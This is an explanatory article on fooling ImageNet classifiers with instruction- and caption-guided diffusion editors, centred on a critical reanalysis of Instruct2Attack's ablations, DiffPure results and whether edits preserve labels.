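# Fooling image classifiers with instruction-guided and text-guided image editors

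## How text-guided editors work, and when a misclassified edit counts as a classifier's failure

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "goldfish". Many of the classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs labeled by what they show, and they do well on similar new photographs. To find out where they go wrong, researchers alter a photograph and run the classifier on it again. For years the usual alteration was faint noise, computed to mislead the classifier without being noticed by people. The result is an adversarial example, an input designed to make a classifier give the wrong label even though the correct label has not changed.

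Several defences reduce the effect of this kind of noise, including smoothing the image and training the classifier on noisy examples. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) recounts that interest has therefore grown in "unrestricted" attacks, which change colours, textures or other visible content. Text-guided editors, models that change a given image according to text, make these changes easy to request. For example, someone types "make it in snow", the editor returns the same street under snow, and the classifier no longer recognises the school bus. If the bus is still there, the classifier has made an error, and the instruction describes the requested edit in words, which noise attacks don't provide.

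But the editor can also make mistakes. If it painted over the bus or distorted its windows, a misclassification may not be the classifier's failure. Judging such cases requires a rough understanding of how editors work.

### Latent diffusion

Most of these editors use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moved this process from pixels to a compressed array of numbers called the latent. This reduces computation, because most of the bits in a digital image record detail that people cannot see, and a model that works on pixels has to process all of it. Stable Diffusion, the public text-to-image model behind many editors, is a latent diffusion model.

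1. **Encode.** An encoder network shrinks the picture by a fixed factor along each side. With a factor of 8, a picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 × 64 positions with a few numbers at each. Call this latent z_0.
2. **Add noise.** At noise level t the latent becomes z_t = √α_t · z_0 + √(1 − α_t) · w, where w is random noise and α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. During training a network receives z_t and t and predicts the noise. Training shrinks the squared difference between that prediction and the noise that actually went in.
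3. **Denoise.** To make an image, the program starts from noise, has the network predict the noise in it, takes some of that away, and repeats, often for 50 or 100 steps.
4. **Decode.** A decoder network turns the finished latent back into pixels.

Text enters at the denoising stage. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, the text embedding, with one vector for each word or piece of a word. Cross-attention layers in the denoising network compare every position in the image with every one of these vectors. They compute a matrix of weights, M = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q comes from the image, K comes from the text embedding, and d is the length of each row of Q and K. Entry Mᵢⱼ is the weight of word j at image position i. For the word "bear", the weights are high where the bear is taking shape.

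Left at that, the text has a rather weak hold on the picture. Guidance strengthens it. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the text and one with an empty prompt, and the program moves past the first in the direction away from the second:

guided prediction = e(empty) + s · [e(text) − e(empty)]

When s = 1, this is the prediction with the text. Stable Diffusion uses s = 7.5 by default, which exaggerates the difference the text makes.

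The decoder produces the whole output image, including the parts nobody asked to change. Encoding and decoding a photograph does not return exactly the same pixels, even when the latent is left unchanged, so an edited photograph differs slightly from its source everywhere, even if the text has no effect.

### Editors that take an instruction

The text given to an image editor can be a command, such as "Remove the hat", or a description of a picture, such as "A puppy with a hat and a smile". Both examples come from the survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024), which credits InstructPix2Pix as the first model to learn editing from commands. Such a model is called an instruction-guided editor.

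Training an editor to follow instructions takes pairs of images that show the same scene before and after an edit, and few such pairs exist. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, generated them. They took 700 captions from a web collection and, for each, wrote by hand an instruction and a caption for the edited image. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these 700 triplets and used it to generate 454,445 more. For the caption "photograph of a girl riding a horse", GPT-3 produced the instruction "have her ride a dragon" and the caption "photograph of a girl riding a dragon". Stable Diffusion then generated an image for each caption, using a technique called prompt-to-prompt (explained below) to keep the two images alike. Brooks and colleagues generated 100 image pairs for each pair of captions, varying how strongly the two images were made to resemble each other.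 They then filtered the image pairs with CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space. A pair passed if its two images were similar enough, if each matched its caption, and if the change between the images pointed in the same direction as the change between the captions. They trained the editor on at most four of the passing image pairs for each pair of captions.

The editor therefore has two inputs besides the noisy latent, the source image and the instruction, and its guidance has two scales. Write e(image, text) for the network's noise prediction and "–" for a blank input. The formula is

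ẽ = e(–, –) + s_I · [e(image, –) − e(–, –)] + s_T · [e(image, text) − e(image, –)]

The first term is the prediction with neither input, so it reflects only images in general. The bracket after s_I is the change from adding the source photograph, and s_I sets how closely the result must resemble that photograph. The bracket after s_T is the further change from adding the instruction, and s_T sets how strongly the edit is applied. When both scales are 1, the terms cancel to leave e(image, text). The network can make predictions with missing inputs because Brooks and colleagues withheld the image in 5% of training examples, the text in another 5%, and both in another 5%.

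The formula follows from the rules of probability. The probability of a latent z given both inputs is proportional to P(z) · P(image | z) · P(text | image, z). Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The sum's slope with respect to z, which is in effect what a diffusion model estimates, has three parts, which match the three terms above. The probability can also be split in the other order, with the text before the image, but Brooks and colleagues found that their order worked better in practice.

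The paper reports the best results with s_T between 5 and 10 and s_I between 1 and 1.5, but both values were tuned by hand for each image it shows. Results are likely to be worse in a study that edits thousands of photographs at fixed settings. The failures the paper lists include excessive changes and edits that also affect objects other than the one named. Some side effects are sensible, such as the ripples that appear in the water when the editor adds boats to a lake. Others reflect bias, as when a request to make people look like doctors or flight attendants also alters their apparent gender.

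The training data give another reason for caution when using an editor to test classifiers. Many of the pairs show one object turning into another, such as a horse into a dragon, and the filters check only that the images are broadly similar. Nothing in the training teaches the editor to preserve a photograph's label. Benchmarks have since measured how often editors change more than they are told to.

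### Editors that take a caption

A caption-guided editor takes a description of the original image and a changed description. If it simply generates the image again from the new caption with the same starting noise, adding "white" to "dog" often changes the dog's shape, as Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) observe in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*. They traced the layout of a generated image to its cross-attention maps, the weights M above, and found that the layout settles in the early steps of denoising. Their method, prompt-to-prompt, runs the old and new captions side by side from the same noise and copies maps from the old run into the new one.

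What it copies depends on the edit. If the user replaces a word, such as "bicycle" with "car", the new run uses the old maps during the early steps and its own maps afterwards. If the user adds a phrase, the words in both captions keep their old maps and the added words get new ones. A user can also multiply the map of a single word, for example to get more or less snow on a mountain. The number of steps with copied maps matters, because copying them in too many steps keeps the new object too close to the old one's outline. In one example from Hertz and colleagues, a requested car comes out as a bicycle.

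All this assumes that the model generated the image itself, from known starting noise. To edit a photograph, the editor must first find noise from which the model would have produced it, a process called inversion. The common method uses DDIM, a deterministic version of denoising, and runs its steps backwards from the photograph's latent to noise. Each reversed step introduces a slight error. These errors stay small without guidance, but editing needs strong guidance, which magnifies them until the reconstruction drifts away from the photograph.

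Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, fixed this by adjusting the embedding of the empty prompt. They first invert the photograph with the guidance scale at 1 and record the latent at every step. Then they denoise the result at the normal scale of 7.5. At each step they adjust the empty prompt's embedding until the next latent is close to the recorded one, then store that embedding. They leave the caption's embedding unchanged, so a user can still edit the photograph by changing the caption. The search takes about a minute per photograph on one A100 graphics processor. Reconstruction works even with a caption from another picture, but editing an object requires a caption that mentions it. The reconstruction can at best match the slightly altered copy, described earlier, that the encoder and decoder produce on their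 own.

A later method, *Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023), drops the search and replaces the empty prompt with the photograph's own caption. The two predictions in the guidance formula are then the same, so their difference is zero and guidance has no errors to magnify. The 2025 version, *Negative Prompt Inversion*, reports visually equivalent reconstructions at more than thirty times the speed.

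### Where an attacker can search

A benign edit is one made without optimising against a classifier. An attacker searches for a version of the edit that the classifier gets wrong. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the classifier's internals and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to any value in the computation would affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs, or not even those. An attacker who can't see the outputs relies on transfer, where an image made to fool one classifier also fools another.

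An attacker or a language model can search over the text by trying different instructions or captions and keeping those that lead to errors. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) also varies captions, one element at a time, but doesn't use the classifier to guide the changes. Words are discrete, so they are hard to optimize with gradients, but the search produces a sentence that anyone can read and try on another photograph.

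Text embeddings are lists of numbers, so gradient methods can optimise them directly. But most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any word, so an attack that starts from "a photo of a dog" may end at an embedding that can't be turned back into text. Mokady and colleagues avoided optimising the caption's embedding for this reason. When they tried it, the method tended to put visual information about the photograph into one or a few of the vectors, which made text-based editing work less well.

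Attacks can also change the editor's latent or its guidance. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) sorts eighteen published diffusion attacks on image classifiers into four groups. Attacks in one group invert a photograph and adjust its latent, and attacks in another steer each denoising step with a signal from the classifier. *Instruct2Attack* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) keeps the instruction fixed and multiplies the two bracketed terms of the InstructPix2Pix formula by arrays of tunable factors between 0 and 1. The instruction remains readable, but it explains little about the misclassification, because the benign edit used the same instruction with different factors.

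Only a search over words produces an instruction that explains the result, and only if the starting noise isn't selected too. Brooks and colleagues show that one photograph and one instruction yield many different edits, depending on that noise. Someone who generates fifty of these edits and keeps the one that fools the classifier has searched the latent, even if the method section describes it differently.

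### Three causes of an error

When an attack adds only faint noise, the original label stays correct, since a change too small to notice cannot turn a bus into a snowplough. Editors can change what an image shows, so its original label may no longer be correct. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) points out that without a limit on the distance from a test image, the test set's label no longer establishes that the classifier is wrong. The definition of a failure therefore has to refer to the new image. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) counts any image as a failure if the classifier disagrees with an oracle that stands for human judgement. *SoK* (2024), which calls examples made from a source image "grounded", also gives the new input its own true label.

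Fazlija and colleagues give the most careful definition. The source image must have exactly one correct label, and the classifier must have got it right. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by returning the image untouched, or by pushing the classifier from one valid label to another. After the edit, the label most people would choose must be the same as before, and the classifier must give a different one. People should also rate the edited image as looking no more modified than the originals do, within a small tolerance. This last condition matters to an attacker who wants to escape notice, but it has no bearing on whether the classifier erred, because an obvious edit can leave the correct label unchanged.

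Suppose a photograph shows a school bus, the editing instruction is "make it in snow", and the classifier labels the edited image "snowplough". This can happen in three ways.

- **A real failure under the named change.** The image shows a bus in snow, and snow is what misleads the classifier. Photographs of actual buses in actual snow should cause similar errors.
- **A changed label.** The editor has put a snowplough where the bus was, or buried the bus until nobody could name it. The classifier may well be right, and the mistake lies in scoring its answer against the old label.
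- **An artefact.** The bus is still a bus, but the editor has smeared its lettering or left a faint texture across the image, and this, rather than the snow, tips the classifier over.

People can detect a changed label by looking at the image. Errors caused by artefacts are harder to detect because they fully meet the definition of an adversarial example, since the label still holds and the classifier is wrong. Such an error is evidence about how the classifier handles this editor's output, and it would be a mistake to report it as a weakness to snow.

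One control is to pass the photograph through the editor without changing the text and see whether the classifier already errs. Another is to repeat the edit with different starting noise or another editor, since a weakness to snow should show up either way. Real photographs of the condition are even better evidence, where they exist. For an optimised attack, the natural control is the benign edit with the same instruction and the same noise. If the classifier gets the benign edit right and the optimised one wrong, the words were not enough to cause the error. The optimiser is built to raise the classifier's error by any change within the limits its designer set, whether that change looks like snow or smears.

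### Measuring what survived the edit

The most direct check is label consistency, the share of edited images that people say still fit their original label. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), a study of attacks that used an older type of generator, follows the usual procedure. Three paid workers chose a label for each of 4,800 adversarial images, and the majority vote matched the intended label for 99.2% of them. The workers chose among twelve categories, ten kinds of scene and two kinds of object. ImageNet has a thousand categories, including many dog breeds, and a worker who would notice a missing dog may not notice that a terrier has become a different breed of terrier.

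In the same study, workers separately judged whether images looked real, which is a different property from keeping a label. They judged 74.7% of the generator's ordinary images to be real, against 70.8% of the adversarial ones with the coarser changes, both far below 99%. Many papers report automatic measures instead of asking people about either property, and two of these measures recur.

LPIPS measures the distance between two images, and a lower value means they are more alike. As *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes the calculation, both images go through a trained network. At several layers, the program scales the network's internal responses with learned weights, takes the difference between the two images' responses, and averages it over all positions. The distance is the sum of these averages. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual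 Metric*, set the weights using a large collection of human judgements about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. They chose patches of 64 × 64 pixels partly to keep the meaning of the picture out of the comparison. LPIPS therefore tracks texture, colour and sharpness, but doesn't measure whether the object in an edited image is still a bus.

The distance between an edited image and its original doesn't show whether the object has changed, as a test by Mokady and colleagues illustrates. They had several editors replace the main object in ImageNet photographs and counted how often a classifier recognised the new object. Text2Live stayed closest to the originals, with an LPIPS distance of 20.0, and succeeded in 47.5% of cases. Null-text inversion had a distance of 29.1 and succeeded in 61.1%, while SDEdit moved furthest, to 31.5, and succeeded in only 36.5%.

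FID compares two sets of images and serves as a measure of realism; lower is better. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it. A network called Inception converts every image into a vector of features, and the program computes the mean m and the covariance C of the vectors in each set. Then

FID = ‖m_1 − m_2‖² + Tr(C_1 + C_2 − 2(C_1C_2)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Labels appear nowhere in this formula. If an editor turned every cat in a collection into one of the dogs and every dog into one of the cats, the set of images would be the same as before, the FID would be zero, and every label would be wrong. The opposite can happen too: flawless snow scenes will raise the FID if the original photographs contain little snow.

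So the human figure is the one that counts, and where a study supplies it, simple arithmetic can correct the classifier's score. Let a be the share of edited images to which the classifier gives the original label, and v the share that still deserve it. The unknown is c, the share for which both are true, and accuracy on the valid images is c/v. Since c cannot exceed a, that accuracy is at most a/v. The images that lost their label make up a share 1 − v. At worst, all of them are among those to which the classifier gave the original label, which leaves c = a − (1 − v). Hence

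(a − (1 − v))/v ≤ accuracy on valid images ≤ a/v

with the lower end cut off at 0 and the upper end at 1.

Suppose a classifier gives 600 of 1,000 edited images their original labels, and people judge that 800 of the 1,000 still deserve them. If all 600 are among the 800, the classifier's accuracy on valid images is 600/800, or 75%. If the 600 instead include all 200 images that no longer deserve their original labels, only 400 are correct and accuracy is 400/800, or 50%. If the classifier scored 80% before editing, the apparent fall of 20 points could be as small as 5 or as large as 30. Accuracy will usually be closer to 75%, because a classifier seldom reports an object that is gone, though it can when the background suggests the old label.

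The formula works only if a and v are measured on the same set of images. Studies of attacks often show people only the images that fooled the classifier. In that case no bound is needed, because the share of those images with an intact label is the share of successes that are classifier errors. Either way, the correction removes only images whose label changed. Images with artefacts keep their label, so they stay in the count.

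## Instruct2Attack: searching inside InstructPix2Pix

In Instruct2Attack (November 2023), Liu and colleagues give InstructPix2Pix a photograph and an instruction such as "make it in snow". They keep both fixed and search over two arrays of numbers that set how strongly the photograph and the instruction steer each part of the picture. This method cut the accuracy of a classifier at the top of a public robustness leaderboard from 78.92% to 4.98%. They believe such failures reflect biases in the training data, where snowy and night-time scenes are less common, but the results in their own tables count against this explanation.

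### What the attack adjusts

Liu and colleagues use images of 256 × 256 pixels, for which the latent is a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers at each position. The two arrays, α and β, have the same shape as the latent, so each holds 4,096 values and the search sets 8,192 in total. Liu and colleagues keep the guidance scales s_I and s_T at 1.5 and 7.5, then multiply the photograph's term by α and the instruction's term by β, entry by entry. All 20 denoising steps use the same arrays.

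The entries of α and β lie between 0 and 1. They all start at 1, which gives the benign edit, so the search can only lower them from there. Lowering an entry of α weakens the photograph's influence at that position in the latent, and lowering an entry of β weakens the instruction's influence. The search never puts more weight on "snow" than the benign edit does, though snow may still become more prominent where the photograph's influence weakens.

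The quantity to maximise is

L = cross-entropy − 100 · max(0, d − 0.3)

Cross-entropy here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the original label, so it grows as that probability falls. d is the LPIPS distance between the edited image and the photograph, computed with the features of AlexNet, an older classifier. The second term is a penalty that is zero while d is at most 0.3 and grows quickly beyond that. Liu and colleagues tried several weights for this penalty, and 28.8% of the images exceeded the limit with a weight of 10, while none did with a weight of 100.

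Each round of the search has three steps.

1. The program runs the 20 denoising steps with the current α and β, always from the same starting noise, and decodes the result.
2. If the classifier gets this image wrong and d is no more than 0.3, the search stops.
3. Otherwise the program computes the gradient of L for all 8,192 entries, keeps only its sign, and moves each entry up or down by 0.1. An entry that would leave the range from 0 to 1 stays at the edge.

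The attack runs for at most 200 rounds. Each denoising step needs three noise predictions, so an image that is hard to attack can require 12,000 predictions. The attack is white-box because it passes gradients from the classifier back through the decoder and the denoising steps. The search is also coarse, because an entry that starts at 1 and changes in increments of 0.1 can take only eleven values.

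Because the search stops at the first success, many of the final images may lie just on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary, where a slight further change could make the classifier label them correctly again.

If an image still exceeds the limit at the end, a repair step adjusts it. The program sets s_T to 0 and raises s_I in steps of 0.2 until the image is close enough to the photograph. It then looks for the largest s_T, up to 20, that keeps the image within the limit. An image edited with the instruction "make it in snow" can therefore end up with hardly any snow and still count as a result for that instruction.

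### Instructions meant to keep the label

Four of the instructions suit any photograph: "make it at night", "make it in snow", "make it a sketch painting" and "make it a vintage photo". GPT-4 writes a fifth for each image, based on the image's category and a caption from BLIP-2, an image-captioning model. For a panda it proposed "Add bamboo in background", and for two dogs in a tub, "Fill the tub with water".

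GPT-4's prompt contains fifty handwritten examples and a list of guidelines. Under the guidelines, GPT-4 must keep the scene plausible and must not turn a beer glass into a wine glass, recolour a green mamba, or move an indoor scene outdoors. The examples are less strict than the guidelines, since one of them takes a stick insect on the hood of a car and puts it "on Mars".

GPT-4 receives neither the photograph nor the edited image. Its guidelines constrain only the wording of the request, and InstructPix2Pix may still damage or replace the object while carrying it out. Some requests are a problem even if InstructPix2Pix carries them out perfectly. For a baby's crib, GPT-4 proposed "Add a teddy bear", but teddy bear is one of ImageNet's thousand categories. A classifier that labeled the edited image "teddy" would be naming something in the picture, yet it would be counted as fooled.

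### Scores on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues used 5,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, the same ones the RobustBench leaderboard uses to rank classifiers. They applied all five instructions to each photograph and averaged the accuracy over the five. They tested six networks, from the small ResNet-18 to the large Swin-L, without a defence and with several defences. For two of the networks, the table gives the percentage of images that received their original label.

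| Classifier | Unaltered photographs | AutoAttack | Noise within LPIPS 0.3 | Instruct2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.11 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 64.02 | 34.96 | 0.00 | 1.42 |
| ResNet-50 behind DiffPure | 70.54 | 69.68 | 68.56 | 46.87 |
| Swin-L, undefended | 85.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.40 |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 78.92 | 59.56 | 1.40 | 4.98 |
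| Swin-L behind DiffPure | 81.40 | 81.02 | 79.86 | 55.18 |

AutoAttack is a standard set of noise attacks, and an adversarially trained classifier has learned from images containing such noise. The adversarially trained Swin-L has an accuracy of 59.56% under AutoAttack but 4.98% under Instruct2Attack, and Liu and colleagues take this gap as a sign of new vulnerabilities.

But the two attacks work under different limits. AutoAttack may change each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. Instruct2Attack has no limit per pixel, only the LPIPS limit on the whole image, and turning a road white changes thousands of pixels by far more than 4 levels. Neither limit can be converted into the other, so the gap between 59.56% and 4.98% doesn't measure how much an editor adds.

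The supplement contains a much fairer comparison. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack adds optimised noise directly to the pixels, with no editor and no text, under the same LPIPS limit of 0.3. It reduces the adversarially trained Swin-L's accuracy to 1.40%. It also did more damage than Instruct2Attack on all sixteen classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested without DiffPure. The leaderboard's best model collapses because of the looser limit, and an attacker can cause this without any instruction.

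Liu and colleagues also noticed that adversarial training seemed to lower accuracy under attack slightly. ConvNeXt-L, for instance, kept 9.32% accuracy with no defence and 4.95% with adversarial training. They suggest this happens because their attack images look natural, and adversarial training lowers accuracy on natural images. That is possible, but one adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 2.52%, above the undefended 2.11%, and accuracy is so low in either case that the differences are weak evidence.

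Images that Instruct2Attack made against one classifier often fooled others. Adversarially trained models averaged 39.90% accuracy on images made against other classifiers, compared with 60.75% under StAdv, an attack that warps the image by shifting pixels slightly. Among undefended models, StAdv transferred a little better, with an average accuracy of 54.71% against 57.15% for Instruct2Attack. In the most striking case, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 17.42% on images made against Swin-L, which Liu and colleagues report as a success rate of 82.58%. But this ResNet-18 already gets 47.08% of the unaltered photographs wrong, so errors it makes without any attack account for more than half of that success rate.

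The results look similar on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. Liu and colleagues took ten photographs of each kind. Accuracy fell from 52.96% to 0.41% for ResNet-18, from 53.70% to 0.61% for ResNet-50 and from 54.50% to 0.73% for DenseNet-161. Ordinary noise reduced all three to zero. With scenes, the instruction itself is more likely to change the correct label. Places365 has categories for a snowfield and a creek, and the instructions include "make it in snow" and, in one of GPT-4's proposals, "Add a stream", so a field edited to add snow may have become a snowfield.

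### DiffPure, and what survives it

Only one defence in the comparison, DiffPure, kept much accuracy. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed this method, which cleans every image before classification. It adds random noise to the image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model trained on ordinary pictures. The added noise masks any faint pattern that an attacker has planted, and the diffusion model fills in detail typical of photographs. DiffPure doesn't require retraining the classifier or knowing in advance what the attack looks like.

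The amount of noise to add is a compromise. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of attacked and clean images can only grow more alike as the noise increases. But too much noise also removes the object. On ImageNet they stop at 0.15 on a scale where 1 is pure noise. They acknowledge that the method is slow and that it can't undo colour corruptions, because diffusion models are themselves sensitive to colour. The colour weakness is a problem when defending against edits that turn a scene white or brown.

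The DiffPure rows in the table above come from attacks that ignored the defence. Liu and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which take the purifier into account. Computing exact gradients through the purifier's many steps takes a lot of memory, so they used BPDA, which runs the purifier normally but computes gradients as if it had returned its input unchanged, and EOT, which averages the gradients over several random runs. To save computation, they used 200 photographs, at most 50 rounds, and only the snow instruction for Instruct2Attack. PGD in the table is a standard noise attack with the pixel limit of 4/255.

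| Classifier behind DiffPure | Unaltered photographs | PGD | Noise within LPIPS 0.3 | Instruct2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.0 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.0 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 9.0 |
| Swin-B | 80.0 | 68.5 | 62.5 | 20.5 |

Here the editor makes the attack stronger. Under the same LPIPS limit and with the same shortcuts, Instruct2Attack lowers ResNet-50's accuracy to 9.0%, while noise lowers it to 46.0%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to natural-looking changes being less likely to disappear during denoising.

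Later work on purification, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025), supports them. Natural pictures fill only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and Yuezhang and Wei found that DiffPure strongly shrinks small changes that lead out of this region and largely preserves those that stay within it. It therefore shrinks static but largely preserves a change that turns one plausible photograph into another. An attack that works through a generator of plausible images will tend to produce changes that survive purification.

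The size of the advantage is less certain, because the noise attacks in this test were weak. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that the BPDA shortcut of treating the purifier as if it did nothing is reasonable for a blur or JPEG compression, which barely change a clean image, but fails for a diffusion purifier, which changes even clean images considerably. *FlowPure* (2025) also classes BPDA as weaker than an attack that uses exact gradients through a stand-in for the purifier, and found that none of the purifiers it compared was practical against an attacker with full gradient access.

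Re-evaluations have lowered DiffPure's scores accordingly. Nie and colleagues had reported 70.64% under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, and *ADBM* (2024) arrived at 45.83% with a more thorough attack. For ImageNet, Nie and colleagues' own test used full gradients and left ResNet-50 at 40.93%, well under the 56.0% in the table above. (The pixel limit was the same, but the photographs differed, and their defended ResNet-50 started lower, at 67.79%.)

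Yuezhang and Wei traced much of DiffPure's apparent strength to its randomness. The purifier draws new noise every time it runs, so an attacker prepares an image against one set of draws and the purifier then uses another. On ImageNet, DiffPure kept 59.0% accuracy against BPDA with EOT. When they fixed the draws so that attacker and defender had the same ones, accuracy under BPDA alone fell to 29.5%. A real attacker couldn't fix the draws, and researchers still disagree about how to count protection that comes from randomness. Either way, better gradients would lower the accuracies in the noise columns.

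Better gradients would probably strengthen Instruct2Attack too, but perhaps by less. If the purifier leaves natural-looking changes almost intact, then computing gradients as if it did nothing causes a smaller error for those changes than for noise. Part of the gap between 9.0% and 46.0% may therefore arise because this approximation suits Instruct2Attack better than the noise-based attack.

### The same snow without the search

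The paper's most informative experiment is an ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes. Liu and colleagues used 500 photographs, the six undefended networks and the same instruction, "make it in snow", throughout. They compared the benign edit with attacks that optimise β alone, α alone, or both.

| Setting | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-B | Swin-L |
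|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 69.6 | 77.4 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 81.6 | 82.4 |
| Snow, nothing optimised | 64.0 | 71.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 82.4 |
| Snow, β optimised | 24.8 | 30.4 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 48.0 | 54.2 |
| Snow, α optimised | 19.0 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 32.6 | 36.0 |
| Snow, both optimised | 2.0 | 2.0 | 11.2 | 13.4 | 10.0 | 8.8 |

Adding snow lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and leaves Swin-L's unchanged. The search then lowers their accuracy by a further 62.0 and 73.6 points, respectively. It changes only the 8,192 numbers, while the instruction, photographs and random seed stay the same.

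Even the 5.6 points may overstate the effect of snow. They amount to a net loss of 28 photographs out of 500, and the editor could have caused some of those losses by redrawing the whole picture. The ablation doesn't include an edit with an empty instruction, which would have separated the two effects.

On ResNet-18, putting the objects in snow does about a twelfth of the damage by itself. It should do much more if the failures came mainly from rare combinations, such as a familiar object in snow, so rarity seems unlikely to be the main cause.

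Liu and colleagues could reasonably reply that a benign edit is only one of the many snow scenes the editor could paint, and that the search may be finding the harder ones. They draw on an earlier argument that adversarial examples which still look like natural images are ordinary failures to generalise. The β row comes closest to testing this reply, since the photograph keeps its full weight there and only the spread of the instruction's influence changes. Swin-L drops substantially, to 54.2%. But α does more damage in all six networks, and it scales a term that contains the photograph but not the instruction.

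The results for the other instructions weaken the reply. Averaged over all 22 combinations of network and defence in the main experiment, accuracy was 17.64% for snow, 17.45% for night, 17.59% for GPT-4's proposals, 16.40% for the sketch and 15.41% for the vintage photo. GPT-4 wrote its proposals for each picture individually and was told to keep the scene plausible. Some of its edits were as mild as "make the field green". If the classifiers failed because the scenes were unusual, such edits should have lowered accuracy much less than snow did. Liu and colleagues present the similar scores as a strength, because the attack isn't sensitive to the prompt. But if the attack works equally well with any instruction, its users can learn very little from it about the effect of a particular one.

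A second set of runs varied the LPIPS limit, with ResNet-18 as the target. Benign edits lie at an average distance of 0.29 from their photographs, so an image held within 0.1 should contain much less snow. ResNet-18's accuracy was 64.0% on the benign edits, but it fell to 15.6% on attacked images at the 0.1 limit and to 3.6% at 0.2. The search therefore lowers accuracy more than the benign snow edits do, with a smaller change to the photograph.

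The DiffPure results support the same conclusion. The undefended Swin-L classifies 8.40% of the attacked images correctly, and 55.18% after DiffPure has cleaned them. If purification preserves changes of scene and removes finer patterns, the cleaned images should still contain most of the snow and darkness, and Swin-L can classify many of them correctly anyway. This evidence is weaker than the ablation for two reasons. The search stops as soon as the classifier errs, so a small change may be enough to correct the classification of many images. The diffusion model could also be redrawing parts of an object that the attack had damaged.

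These results don't rule out a general weakness to snow in classifiers. The ablation covers one instruction and only undefended networks. An adversarially trained Swin-L might do badly on benign snow edits, but Liu and colleagues give no figure for this, even though their headline result uses that model. The transfer results have the same gap, so plain snow or a sketched style may account for some of the errors on adversarially trained models.

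### How many labels could have changed

The search might also have destroyed the objects, since weakening the photograph's influence wherever that hurts the classifier most could plausibly erase a dog's head. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports asking people whether the edited images still match their labels. The safeguards are GPT-4's guidelines, which apply only to the words, and the LPIPS limit, which measures how closely the edited image resembles the original, not whether the object still belongs to the same category.

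The adversarially trained Swin-L gave the original label to 4.98% of the edited images. If its accuracy was still 78.92% on images whose original labels remained correct, then by the a/v bound from the previous section, at most 4.98/78.92, or 6.3%, of the edited images could have kept their labels. Changed labels alone could therefore explain the fall in accuracy only if about 94% of the images no longer matched their original labels.

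Less extreme losses would leave the result largely intact. If half the images no longer matched their label, accuracy on the rest would be at most 10%, and if three quarters no longer did, it would be at most 20%. The attack causes so many errors that even a poor editor could not account for all of them. When a benign edit lowers accuracy by only a few points, however, a modest number of spoiled images could explain the entire drop.

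The transfer results give a rough lower bound on how many images kept their original label. ResNet-18 gave that label to 17.42% of the images made against Swin-L. If ResNet-18 rarely names an object that isn't there, at least about 17% of the images kept their label, nearly three times the 6.3% that the changed-label explanation allows. Swin-L's accuracy on valid images is then at most 4.98/17.42, or 29%. For the undefended Swin-L, the purified images give a higher lower bound. The classifier recognised 55.18% of them, so its accuracy on valid images before purification was at most about 15%. These bounds are estimates, because classifiers sometimes guess an object from its background and a purifier may restore a missing object, but they would have to be badly wrong for changed labels alone to explain the low accuracy.

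So Swin-L misclassifies many images that still show the right object. The ablation indicates that snow is seldom the reason. The remaining explanation is patterns that the search introduced, which may look like smears, odd textures or nothing in particular. It is unknown how many of the other errors come from edits that changed the correct label. Showing people a few hundred images would have given a usable estimate.

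### Later work

Liu and colleagues hoped that the attack would help diagnose how models fail, and that its images could serve as extra training data. But Zhu (2024), in *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, argues that attacks based on noise, image editing or latents often produce images with too little meaning for people to understand why a model would fail under natural conditions. This criticism fits the ablation well. Zhu instead searches over the words of a prompt, so the search produces a sentence.

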